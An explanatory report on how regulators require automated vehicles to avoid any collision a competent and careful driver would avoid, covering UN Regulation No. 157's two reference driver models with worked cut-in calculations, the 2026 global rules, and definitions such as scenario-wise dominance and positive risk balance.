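# Requiring an automated vehicle to do at least as well as a reference driver, and checking that it does

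## What does it mean to require a car to avoid every collision a careful driver would avoid?

An automated vehicle has a driving system that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as on motorways or inside one city. An authority approving such a vehicle needs a definition of "safe enough" that it can apply. One family of safety rules defines it by comparison with a human driver. The vehicle must avoid every collision that a competent and careful driver would have avoided in the same situation.

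Suppose an automated car is driving at 60 km/h on a dry motorway. A slower car in the next lane, travelling at 40 km/h, moves sideways at 1 metre per second into the space ahead, which engineers call a cut-in. The gap between the cars shrinks at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second. If they collide, an inspector applying a comparative rule has to ask whether a careful driver in the same place would have avoided the collision before concluding that the automated car failed.

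Whether a driver can avoid the collision depends largely on the gap. If the slower car enters the lane 30 metres ahead, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed, assuming neither vehicle changes speed) is 5.4 seconds. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² removes the extra 20 km/h while the gap shrinks by less than 8 metres, so any attentive driver can avoid a collision. If the slower car enters 2 metres ahead, the time to collision is only 0.36 seconds. A driver who needs 0.75 seconds to brake after noticing the danger hits the other car before the brakes engage, unless its sideways drift gave some earlier warning.

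A *scenario* is a starting situation together with what the other road users and the surroundings do, or the rules that determine what they do. In the example, the scenario includes the two speeds, the gap, the dry road and the sideways movement, but not how the car behind responds. A *run* is the full record over time of one driver going through one scenario. The *reference driver* is a computational model of a careful, competent human driver. A scenario is *preventable* if the reference driver avoids the collision in it. A *violation* is a preventable scenario in which the automated vehicle does not avoid the collision.

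| | Reference driver avoids the collision | Reference driver collides |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated vehicle avoids the collision** | Requirement met | Better than required |
| **Automated vehicle collides** | Violation | No violation |

The comparison therefore needs two runs of the same scenario. In an accident on a real road, only one of them took place, so someone has to work out what the careful driver would have done.

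An absolute rule avoids that difficulty. For example, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, requires a vehicle moving at up to 60 km/h to stay at least as far behind the vehicle in front as it travels in a prescribed time. For a passenger car at 60 km/h the time is 1.6 seconds, so the minimum distance is 16.67 m/s × 1.6 s = 26.7 metres. An inspector can check this with a distance sensor and a speedometer, without any theory of how people drive.

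If a car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the automated vehicle is left well short of the required 26.7 metres through no act of its own. The drafters therefore had to write an exception for cut-ins, under which the vehicle must restore the distance at the next available opportunity, without harsh braking unless an emergency manoeuvre is necessary. The comparative rule needs no such exception because the shortfall alone doesn't breach it. The test is whether a careful driver, faced with the same 15 metres, would have avoided hitting the other car.

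### The wording of Regulation No. 157

Regulation No. 157, which dates from 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself while bringing the car to a safe stop.

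The central duty in United Nations Regulation No. 157 is that the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex defines "preventable" for three kinds of critical scenario: the cut-in, the cut-out (the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which may expose a stationary obstacle) and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. It classifies scenarios as preventable or unpreventable based on the "simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver". If the simulated driver reacts and still hits the other car, the scenario counts as unpreventable.

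It is less clear how binding the simulation is. The main text states the firm obligation in words, but the precise details are in an annex titled "Guidance". Under the annex, manufacturers and authorities "can" take guidance from either of two driver models, performance model 1 and performance model 2. However, the annex later lists numerical settings for the second model that "shall be used".

The careful driver also doesn't set an upper limit on what the system must do. The sentence immediately after the ban on preventable collisions requires the system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely and without causing another one, with no reference to what a human could do. The drafters also expected automated vehicles to avoid some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards. If a car could have stopped in time, its manufacturer would have a weak defence in arguing that a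 person could not.

United Nations Regulation No. 157 makes a second comparison in its annex on safety documentation, which defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Unlike the test for cut-ins, this one sums risk over all kinds of driving, so a vehicle could pass while still crashing in particular situations that a careful driver handles. The cut-in test sorts scenarios into preventable and unpreventable, so safer driving elsewhere cannot make up for a crash in a preventable scenario.

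The choice of human driver also matters. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which set the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, originally used nearly the same definition of unreasonable risk. But it compared the automated vehicle with "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations, without specifying that the manual vehicle be driven competently and carefully. This omission lowers the standard considerably, because ordinary traffic includes tired, distracted and drunk drivers, and a vehicle that only matches ordinary traffic may fall well short of a competent and careful driver.

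### The global rules of 2026

Regulation No. 157 applies to one function on one class of road. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN forum in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). It held two votes on identical sets of rules because two separate treaties govern vehicle standards. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition but includes the United States, Canada and China. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part and voted unanimously in favour, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald.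 Thirteen countries voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement.

The January 2026 draft global regulation, which covers automated driving in general, keeps the comparison used for motorway lane keeping. Its central principle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that the system may pose no unreasonable risk to safety and has to drive no worse than a competent and careful human would. Manufacturers have to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor their vehicles after sale. They also have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that catalogues the working documents of UN vehicle regulation, summarises these requirements.

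Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the treaty's 62 parties have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them (at least 13) do so, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027. This agrees with the January date that François Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the rules, gave to AFP. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force roughly a month after the June vote, but the treaty procedure takes longer.

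A separate guidance document, still in draft, covers what a manufacturer must do to show that its vehicle is as safe as a competent and careful driver. Britain proposed new wording on this point on 31 May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). It proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver, taking account of national differences. The proposal named two types of method, one based on a reference driver and one based on behaviour.

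A revised version went to a meeting in Brussels in July. GlobalAutoRegs' summary, which has the same title, describes the careful driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers may use different approaches or combine several, depending on how they build their safety argument, and no single approach is presumed better. If they use data on how a population of drivers behaves, they should select, process and interpret it appropriately.

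This arrangement is looser than the one for lane keeping. One manufacturer could simulate a reference driver in thousands of scenarios while a competitor argued from the observed behaviour of its vehicles, and the authority would have to judge each explanation. The latitude makes sense because the annex to Regulation No. 157 covers three motorway manoeuvres, and in one of its two models the driver can only brake. Such a model is of little help at a city junction where a cyclist and a delivery van are both turning. But a concept that each manufacturer interprets for itself is hard to enforce, and even harder to use for comparing manufacturers. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments on NHTSA RFC Re UNECE ADS GTR* (2026), submitted to the American road safety regulator in response to the draft, argued that regulators should evaluate the system as a driver and hold it to "demonstrable, enforceable standards".

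Some countries may add the detail themselves. At the January 2026 session, China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the global draft and adds further, more detailed provisions, according to the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces.

The guidance is not yet final. The Brussels meeting worked through nearly 60 requests for changes, and a consolidated draft dated 18 September followed (document list, GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). At its session of 14–18 September, the working party asked for the draft to go to the World Forum as an informal document in November 2026. It is due to return as an official document, for possible adoption, in March 2027 (session report, GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). If both timetables hold, Regulation No. 185 will be in force for several weeks before its official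 guidance exists. A second phase of work on the rules is to start in December 2026, with proposed amendments due by January 2029, so the wording could still change.

### Why regulators find the comparison attractive

No vehicle, however good, could satisfy a flat ban on collisions, because other road users can always create a situation that no braking or steering will resolve, for example by cutting in 2 metres ahead at a much lower speed. United Nations Regulation No. 157 acknowledges that the system may not fully achieve its duty to respond to collision risks outside certain stated conditions. A regulator who wants a strict rule that a vehicle can satisfy therefore needs a line between avoidable and unavoidable collisions. Comparison with a careful driver provides one that the public already accepts, since it is close to what people expect of each other on the road.

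The requirement also spares the regulator from writing down how to drive. The lane-change provisions in the same regulation show how much detail that takes. When the automated vehicle moves in front of an approaching car, it may not force that car to brake harder than 3.0 m/s². The calculation allows the other driver 0.4 seconds before braking begins if the automated vehicle was visibly moving sideways for at least a second beforehand, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. The distance between the two must never fall below what the automated vehicle covers in one second. Lane changes on the way to an emergency stop have another set of numbers, starting with 3.7 m/s². All these rules cover one manoeuvre on roads without pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic. A complete list for city streets would be enormous, and it would still miss situations nobody had foreseen. A requirement to drive at least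 as well as a careful person covers those situations too, in principle.

The rule looks simpler than it is, because any knowledge of how to drive that it leaves out must be built into the reference driver.

### From words to a computation

Lawyers have long worked with standards of this kind. A court can decide whether a driver was careless by hearing what happened and asking what a reasonable person would have done, without having to settle any other case. But an authority that approves a vehicle type has to judge, before the vehicles go on sale, how the system will act in far more situations than it could hold hearings on.

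If the slower car in the earlier cut-in example enters the lane 5 metres ahead, the time to collision is 0.9 seconds. Performance model 2 in United Nations Regulation No. 157 has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and a maximum braking rate of 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by about 4.2 metres during the reaction time and by another 2.6 metres while the driver brakes to 40 km/h, even if full braking starts at once. The total of 6.8 metres is more than the 5 available. A driver with these abilities avoids the collision only by starting to react roughly a third of a second before the other car enters the lane, when it is still some 30 centimetres away from it. Two experienced driving instructors could disagree about whether a competent and careful driver would have noticed the drift that early, and the words "competent and careful" are too vague to settle the disagreement.

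A driver model defines which collisions a careful driver would avoid by specifying when the driver notices a hazard, how long the reaction takes, and how hard the car brakes. Anyone who runs the same model on the same scenario gets the same answer. The software for performance model 2 is openly available, so a manufacturer can check thousands of cut-ins before applying for approval. But the answer is only as good as the numbers chosen for the model. Regulation No. 157 offers two models of the careful driver. The first brakes at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²), and the second at up to 6 m/s². In a close enough cut-in, the two models can disagree about whether a careful driver would have avoided the collision.

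## How do the regulatory driver models decide when and how hard to brake?

Performance model 1 brakes harder than performance model 2, but in a cut-in like the earlier example it starts braking later and so needs a larger gap to avoid a collision. Annex 3 of United Nations Regulation No. 157 describes both models in enough detail to calculate by hand when each driver brakes and how much room each one needs.

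### Performance model 1

The first model divides the driver's response into perception, decision and reaction. Cars always drift a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores sideways movement until the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane (the annex's "normal wandering distance"). The driver then spends 0.4 seconds evaluating the risk, and the car begins to slow 0.75 seconds after that. On a dry road the deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². Its rate of change, called jerk, is 12.65 m/s² per second. If the other car is already fully in front, the driver reaches 0.85 g in the same 0.6 seconds.

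The other car must also be close enough for the driver to see a danger, and the annex sets that limit at a time to collision of 2 seconds. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the driver sees no danger in a car more than 11.1 metres ahead.

According to the annex, these numbers reflect the behaviour of attentive drivers in cars with driver assistance systems. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) points out that the Regulation gives no source or rationale for the values, although a 2022 document from JAMA, the Japanese car makers' association, provides some background. The paper also compares both models with human drivers in near-crashes, which bears on whether the values are right.

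### The standard cut-in under model 1

The standard example is the cut-in from the previous section. On a dry road, a car travelling at 40 km/h moves sideways at 1 m/s into the lane of a car behind it travelling at 60 km/h. We also assume that the car cutting in starts from the centre of its lane, reaches its sideways speed at once and keeps a constant forward speed. The gap is the distance from the front bumper of the car behind to the rear bumper of the car cutting in when the sideways movement begins. In the previous section, we measured it later, when the car entered the lane.

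At 1 m/s the other car takes 0.375 seconds to leave the wandering zone. Evaluation adds 0.4 seconds and the delay adds another 0.75, so the driver starts to brake after 1.525 seconds. By then the gap between the cars, closing at 5.56 m/s, has shrunk by 8.5 metres.

While the deceleration builds up, the driver sheds 2.3 m/s of the 5.56 m/s and the gap shrinks by another 2.9 metres. Full braking removes the remaining 3.3 m/s in 0.43 seconds, over 0.7 metres. Braking therefore uses up 3.6 metres, and the whole response takes 12.1 metres. The driver avoids the collision if the initial gap is larger than that and hits the other car if it is smaller. (There is a trivial exception below about 0.3 metres, where the faster car is already past before the other one arrives.)

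More generally, the gap this driver needs is

closing speed × (0.375 m ÷ sideways speed + 1.15 s) + braking distance

where the braking distance depends only on the closing speed. A faster swerve makes the task easier for this driver, since the other car leaves the wandering zone sooner. At 2 m/s sideways the boundary falls from 12.1 to 11.0 metres.

The 2-second limit doesn't affect these results, because with an initial gap of 12.1 metres the time to collision is already down to 1.8 seconds when the other car leaves the wandering zone. For larger gaps, the annex doesn't specify exactly when the driver applies the limit, so the result depends on how one reads it. As Olleja and colleagues describe it, the driver first completes the reaction time and then brakes once the time to collision is under 2 seconds. In the standard cut-in with an initial gap of more than 19.6 metres, this driver waits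 until 11.1 metres are left and then needs 3.6 of them to brake.

One could also read the annex as starting the 0.4- and 0.75-second periods only when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. The driver would still avoid a collision in the standard cut-in, by about a metre. But at closing speeds above roughly 35 km/h, this driver would hit the other car however far ahead it had changed lanes, which hardly describes a careful person. The first reading has the same problem only at closing speeds above roughly 100 km/h.

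Programmers have filled in other details themselves. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), a study of how the choice of scenario parameters affects test results, uses a version in which the driver first lifts off the accelerator, slowing the car at 0.4 m/s², and the brakes then raise the deceleration to 7.59 m/s². If this first stage filled the whole 0.75-second delay, the boundary in the standard cut-in would move from 12.1 to about 11.6 metres.

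### Performance model 2

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, takes its name from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true and has a value between 0 and 1. Its driver rates how dangerous the situation is and brakes in proportion. Before that, the driver makes a lateral check to see whether the two cars are on course to meet at all. The check identifies a risk only if all four of these conditions hold:

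- the rear of the other car is ahead of the driver's front bumper;
- the other car is moving towards the driver's car;
- the driver's car is faster;
- the sideways distance between the cars, divided by the sideways speed, is less than the time the driver needs to pass the other car completely, plus 0.1 seconds.

The last condition rules out cases where the faster car passes before the slower one has crossed over. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) reproduces the Regulation's cut-ins in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.9 metres wide and 4.3 metres long. Two such cars in the centres of neighbouring lanes are 1.6 metres apart. A car cutting in at 1 m/s covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, but the driver in the standard cut-in, with an initial gap of 8 metres, would need 3.0 seconds to pass it. The check identifies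 a risk as soon as the sideways movement begins, because the model has no wandering zone for cut-ins.

The longitudinal check then uses two measures. The Proactive Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (PFS) rates whether the driver could stop in time if the other car suddenly braked to a standstill. Let *v* be the driver's speed, *w* the other car's speed and *x* the gap, with the constants in the table below. The model calculates a safe distance S₁ and an unsafe distance U₁:

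S₁ = vτ + v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) + d

U₁ = vτ + v²/(2B) − w²/(2c)

PFS = (S₁ + d − x) / (S₁ − U₁), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Reaction time | 0.75 s |
| b | Comfortable deceleration | 4 m/s² |
| B | Maximum deceleration | 6 m/s² |
| c | Maximum deceleration of the other car | 7 m/s² |
| d | Distance left when both cars have stopped | 2 m |
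| – | Maximum jerk | 12.65 m/s³ |

The first term is the distance the driver covers before braking, the second is the driver's stopping distance, and the third is the other car's stopping distance. S₁ assumes that the driver brakes comfortably, while U₁ assumes that the driver brakes as hard as possible. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), who restate the model as an algorithm in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the 2 metres appear twice, in S₁ and in the formula for PFS.

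At the start of the standard cut-in, S₁ is 40.4 metres and U₁ is 26.8 metres. PFS is therefore 1 for gaps below 28.8 metres, falls linearly as the gap widens, and is 0 for gaps above 42.4 metres.

The second measure, the Critical Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (CFS), concerns a more immediate danger. It assumes that the other car keeps its speed and rates whether the driver can slow to that speed before the gap runs out. The calculation starts from the driver's current acceleration *a*, which is negative during braking. The model sets a′ to the larger of *a* and −4 m/s², so it never counts on more than comfortable braking during the reaction time. The driver's expected speed after that time is v′ = v + a′τ, and the gap will have shrunk by

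n = ((v + v′)/2 − w) τ

If the driver will still be the faster of the two (v′ > w), the safe and unsafe distances are

S₂ = n + (v′ − w)²/(2b)

U₂ = n + (v′ − w)²/(2B)

Otherwise, S₂ and U₂ both equal (v − w)²/(2|a′|), the distance over which the current braking will eliminate the difference in speed. CFS is (S₂ − x)/(S₂ − U₂), again kept between 0 and 1. When S₂ and U₂ are equal, CFS jumps from 0 to 1.

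In the standard cut-in, the gap shrinks by 4.2 metres during the reaction time, before any braking. It then shrinks by another 3.9 metres under comfortable braking, or 2.6 metres under maximum braking. S₂ is therefore 8.0 metres and U₂ is 6.7 metres, both far below the corresponding distances for PFS.

The two measures determine how hard the driver brakes:

- if CFS is 0, the deceleration is PFS × 4 m/s²;
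- if CFS is above 0, it is 4 m/s² + CFS × 2 m/s².

The driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after identifying a risk, and the deceleration then rises at the maximum jerk. In Xiao and colleagues' algorithm, this delay occurs only once. After that, the braking follows the current values of PFS and CFS as fast as the jerk limit allows.

The algorithm by Xiao and colleagues also fixes two problems in the printed formulas. The Regulation omits the absolute value around a′, so during braking the safe distance in the second case is negative and CFS drops to 0, even though the driver may need to brake hard. The algorithm restores the absolute value. The printed definition of PFS gives no value for gaps under 2 metres, so the algorithm treats those gaps as fully unsafe. The calculation below uses both fixes.

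### The standard cut-in under model 2

Suppose the other car starts to move over with a gap of 8 metres. Both checks identify a risk immediately, and the driver starts to brake after 0.75 seconds, almost 0.8 seconds earlier than under model 1. By then the gap has shrunk by 4.2 metres to 3.8 metres. This is well under the 6.7 metres at which CFS reaches 1, so the driver aims for the full 6 m/s². Braking takes 0.47 seconds to build up to that level, and the gap shrinks by another 2.4 metres in that time. It shrinks by a further 1.4 metres before full braking removes the remaining difference in speed. The total is 4.2 + 2.4 + 1.4 = 8.0 metres, which leaves no space between the two cars.

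| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver notices the other car's movement | 0.375 s | 0 s |
| Braking starts | 1.525 s | 0.75 s |
| Gap lost before braking | 8.5 m | 4.2 m |
| Maximum deceleration | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Gap lost during braking | 3.6 m | 3.8 m |
| Initial gap needed | 12.1 m | about 8.0 m |

The figure for model 2 is a hand estimate. With an initial gap of at least 8.9 metres, comfortable braking is enough. Between 8.0 and 8.9 metres, the driver brakes harder but eases off as soon as 4 m/s² would just suffice, and the cars reach equal speeds with almost no space between the bumpers. In that range, a simulation's time step could change the result from a near miss to contact. The missing absolute value makes a difference of similar size. If the formula were programmed exactly as the Regulation prints it, but gaps under 2 metres still counted as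 unsafe, the driver would relax to 4 m/s² too soon and need an initial gap of about 8.4 metres.

Even so, when the other car begins its lane change roughly 8 to 12 metres ahead, only one of the two official drivers avoids the collision. The previous section's example, in which a car enters the lane 5 metres ahead, falls within this range. With the lane and car widths used by Alms and colleagues, that car needs 0.8 seconds to reach the line, so it was 9.4 metres ahead when it began to move over. The driver in model 2 brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and avoids it by about half a metre. The driver in model 1 has barely begun to brake when the cars meet, and hits the other car at a relative speed of 19 km/h.

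If an automated vehicle crashed in that scenario, an inspector would record a violation under model 2 but not under model 1, and the Regulation doesn't settle which result is right.

### Reacting to an emergency and anticipating one

The difference between the boundaries comes entirely from timing. Under model 1, the gap shrinks by an extra 4.3 metres before braking starts, and harder braking recovers only about 0.2 metres of that. Model 1's driver must see the other car leave its normal path and then think about it before braking. By the time the brakes act, the other car has been over the lane line for 0.7 seconds and is less than a tenth of a second from the driver's path. Model 2's driver starts to slow just before the other car reaches the line.

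The models also differ in what they treat as a reason to brake. Suppose the initial gap is 35 metres. Model 1's driver does nothing for more than four seconds, until the gap is down to 11.1 metres, then brakes hard for a short time and ends with over 7 metres to spare. Model 2's driver has begun to slow after 0.75 seconds, when the gap is 30.8 metres and PFS is 0.85, and brakes at up to 3.4 m/s². Braking at 0.5 m/s² would be enough if the car ahead kept its speed, but PFS allows for the chance that it will brake sharply.

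This was a deliberate choice. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) criticised the models in the original 2021 Regulation because their drivers either did nothing or braked fully. It argued that defensive drivers brake early and comfortably to avoid emergencies. The paper found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of scenarios that count as unpreventable, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model classified real traffic data best of the four models compared. That model then went into the proposal to amend the Regulation, with the stated aim of setting a higher standard for the first automated vehicles on the market. The paper was written by the model's own designers, so its favourable findings deserve some caution, but the direction of the effect agrees with the arithmetic above.

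It also agrees with the simulations by Alms and colleagues, who ran several driver models through a grid of cut-ins with initial gaps of up to 60 metres and sideways speeds of 0.1 to 3 m/s. The driver from model 1 collided in 25.5% of cases at speeds up to 60 km/h and 26.9% between 70 and 130 km/h, compared with 5.6% and 11.5% for the Fuzzy Safety Model. A simpler driver derived from the Regulation's main text fell in between, with 14.9% and 20.8%. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* describes this driver as braking at 6 m/s², starting 0.35 seconds after the time to collision drops below a limit that depends on speed. The percentages indicate how much stricter a standard the Fuzzy Safety Model sets for an automated vehicle, but not how often such drivers would crash in traffic, because they count every cut-in on the grid, including many that hardly ever happen.

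Neither driver model can steer, so a collision that a person could avoid only by swerving counts as unpreventable, which makes both models lenient in this respect. Xiao and colleagues state formally that any collision the Fuzzy Safety Model avoids by braking was avoidable, but that the model may not avoid every avoidable collision. The share of collisions it avoids is therefore a lower bound on the share that were avoidable.

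Leaving out steering matters more away from motorways. When Xiao and colleagues replayed simulated collisions with the model's braking in place of the original response, it prevented 88.7% of those in city traffic but only 57.5% at roundabouts. They suggest that a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a collision on curved paths, where much of the movement is sideways. The collisions at roundabouts may also have been harder to avoid, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Leaving out steering is easier to defend on the roads that Regulation No. 157 covers, where a swerve may take the car into fast traffic in the next lane.

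### Cut-outs and sudden braking

In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. Model 1 uses the same wandering zone and 0.4-second evaluation as before, but its 2-second limit now applies to time headway (the gap divided by the driver's own speed) instead of time to collision. Model 2 skips the lateral check, since the obstacle is already in the lane, and calculates PFS and CFS for the obstacle. Its driver's reaction time can't begin until the centre of the departing car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of the lane, presumably because that car blocks the view.

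That last condition reduces model 2's head start to the 0.4 seconds that model 1's driver spends on evaluation, because both drivers now wait for the same sideways movement. At 60 km/h, counting from the moment the departing car leaves the wandering zone, model 1's driver needs about 42 metres to stop and model 2's about 40. At 130 km/h, model 1's driver needs about 138 metres and model 2's about 144, because the stronger braking in model 1 outweighs its slower reaction at high speed. Model 2 can therefore be the more lenient model in a cut-out, although it is the more demanding one in a cut-in. These are hand calculations that assume model 1 brakes at 0.774 g; at 0.85 g, its advantage at high speed would be larger.

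When the car ahead brakes suddenly, model 1's driver begins the 0.4-second evaluation once that car's deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². According to the annex, a driver following 2 seconds behind can cope with braking of up to 1 g. A rough check at 60 km/h supports this. Braking at 1 g, the car ahead stops in 14.2 metres, while the driver behind travels 19.2 metres before braking and 23.2 metres while braking. The gap therefore shrinks by 28.2 metres, which is less than the 33.3 metres that a 2-second headway provides.

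Model 2 again drops the lateral check and applies PFS and CFS to the car ahead. At the same speed and distance, its driver identifies a risk once that car has slowed by about 3 km/h, however gently it is braking. When both cars are travelling steadily at 60 km/h, PFS falls to 0 only once the gap reaches 31.4 metres, but the Regulation's minimum following distance at that speed is 26.7 metres. At that minimum distance, the model 2 driver brakes at 1.4 m/s² even though the car ahead is holding a steady speed.

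## When is an automated vehicle at least as safe as the reference driver?

An authority that runs an automated vehicle and a reference driver through thousands of scenarios needs a rule for turning the pairs of results into one verdict. Several rules are in use or under discussion, and a vehicle can pass one and fail another on the same results.

### Definitions, from strictest to loosest

Suppose at first that each driver always responds to a given scenario in the same way, as the two models in United Nations Regulation No. 157 do. Let A(s) be the harm when the automated vehicle goes through scenario s, and R(s) the harm when the reference driver does. Harm could be measured by the impact speed or the chance of a serious injury, and it is zero if there is no collision and positive otherwise.

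The strictest definition is *dominance on severity*:

A(s) ≤ R(s) for every scenario s

The vehicle must avoid every collision that the reference driver avoids, and where the reference driver crashes, the vehicle must not do more harm.

*Scenario-wise dominance* drops the requirement about harm in unpreventable scenarios. Let a(s) be 1 if the automated vehicle collides and 0 if it doesn't, and let r(s) be the same for the reference driver. The definition is then

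a(s) ≤ r(s) for every scenario s

The inequality fails only when a(s) = 1 and r(s) = 0, and we call this a violation. The cut-in test in Regulation No. 157 works this way. In the standard cut-in with an initial gap of 12 metres, the driver from performance model 1 brakes slightly too late and hits the other car at about 3 km/h. An automated vehicle that never braked would hit it at 20 km/h without committing a violation, although it might still breach the Regulation's separate duty to avoid any collision it safely can.

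If either driver is random, for example because reaction times vary, the same scenario can end differently each time. Let p(s) be the probability that the automated vehicle collides in scenario s, and q(s) the probability that the reference driver does. *Dominance in collision probability* requires

p(s) ≤ q(s) for every scenario s

For drivers who always respond in the same way, both probabilities are 0 or 1, and this is the same as scenario-wise dominance.

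The two remaining definitions no longer compare the drivers within each scenario. They need a distribution that states how often each scenario occurs. *Stochastic dominance* of the severity distribution requires

P(A > h) ≤ P(R > h) for every level of harm h ≥ 0

If harm means impact speed, the vehicle must have no more collisions in total than the reference driver, no more above 20 km/h, no more above 50 km/h, and so on. When all scenarios have equal weight, one can check this by listing each driver's collisions from worst to mildest. The vehicle's worst collision must be no worse than the reference driver's worst, its second worst no worse than the reference driver's second worst, and so on. The paired collisions may come from different scenarios.

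*Aggregate superiority* requires only a lower average:

E[A] < E[R]

An average allows trade-offs between kinds of harm, so someone has to decide how many broken arms count as much as one death. Stochastic dominance does not require that decision. If every collision counts equally, aggregate superiority means a lower collision rate.

Dominance on severity implies stochastic dominance, so the vehicle's average severity is no higher than the reference driver's, whatever the distribution of scenarios. Scenario-wise dominance guarantees only that the vehicle has no more collisions than the reference driver. The vehicle could still cause more harm, because scenario-wise dominance ignores how severe its collisions are in unpreventable scenarios.

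### An example with 10,000 scenarios

Suppose an authority simulates 10,000 equally weighted scenarios and gets these results:

| | Reference driver avoids the collision | Reference driver collides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated vehicle avoids the collision** | 9,900 | 35 | 9,935 |
| **Automated vehicle collides** | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| **Total** | 9,905 | 95 | 10,000 |

The vehicle has 65 collisions, 32% fewer than the reference driver's 95. It is better on average but violates scenario-wise dominance five times.

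The totals alone are not enough to work out the number of violations. If both drivers had collided in 65 scenarios and only the reference driver had collided in another 30, the totals would still be 65 and 95, but there would be no violations. If the two drivers had never collided in the same scenario, the same totals would mean 65 violations.

The vehicle's lead over the reference driver also depends on the weights. If each of the five scenarios with a violation occurred more than seven times as often as the other scenarios in the table, the vehicle would have the higher collision rate. Those five scenarios would count as violations under any weights.

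A vehicle can also have fewer collisions than the reference driver but cause more harm. If 10% of the reference driver's 95 collisions caused a serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries would be 9.5. If 15% of the vehicle's 65 collisions did, perhaps because it braked late in the 60 scenarios where both crash, the expected number would be 9.75.

### Positive risk balance

In regulation, aggregate superiority is called *positive risk balance*. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the idea to a German ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if they were expected to cause less harm than human driving. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), the usual measure is a lower fatality rate than comparable human-driven vehicles,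 but a fuller measure would also include major and minor injuries and perhaps property damage.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk from scenarios. For a list of separate scenarios, the calculation is

risk = sum over all scenarios of w(s) × p(s) × k(s)

where w(s) is how often the scenario occurs, p(s) is the probability of a crash in it, and k(s) is the consequence of a crash, such as the severity of injury. The same paper mentions a related French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (overall at least as good), which compares a new system with existing ones.

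Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that Regulation No. 157 and the European Union's rules define "unreasonable" risk without defining risk itself. An authority must therefore infer from context which harms to count in this calculation.

Choosing the human baseline is even harder. Koopman and Widen give the example of comparing a new automated vehicle on empty city streets in fair weather with the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow or drunk. The road alone can matter as much as the driver. They note that fatality rates per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

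They also warn of a "risk subsidy". Suppose a fleet of automated vehicles has 10% fewer deaths than human-driven cars, but only because every vehicle has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Switching on the automated driver could make each vehicle more dangerous, and the fleet would still look safer than the average car. A fair comparison would be with human drivers in the same vehicles.

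Simulation makes that possible, since both drivers can have the same car, road and weather. But the average then depends on the driver model and the choice of scenarios. In *Safety assurance of automated driving systems. Raising the level of ambition*, a 2020 presentation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi described an industry proposal to adjust a driver model until its simulated accident rate comes close to the actual rate on German motorways. An automated system with a lower simulated rate would count as safe enough. They objected that the proposal lacked transparency and did not prove that the model and scenarios were representative. A driver model adjusted to match the overall accident rate also represents ordinary drivers rather than careful ones.

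### Should five violations prevent approval?

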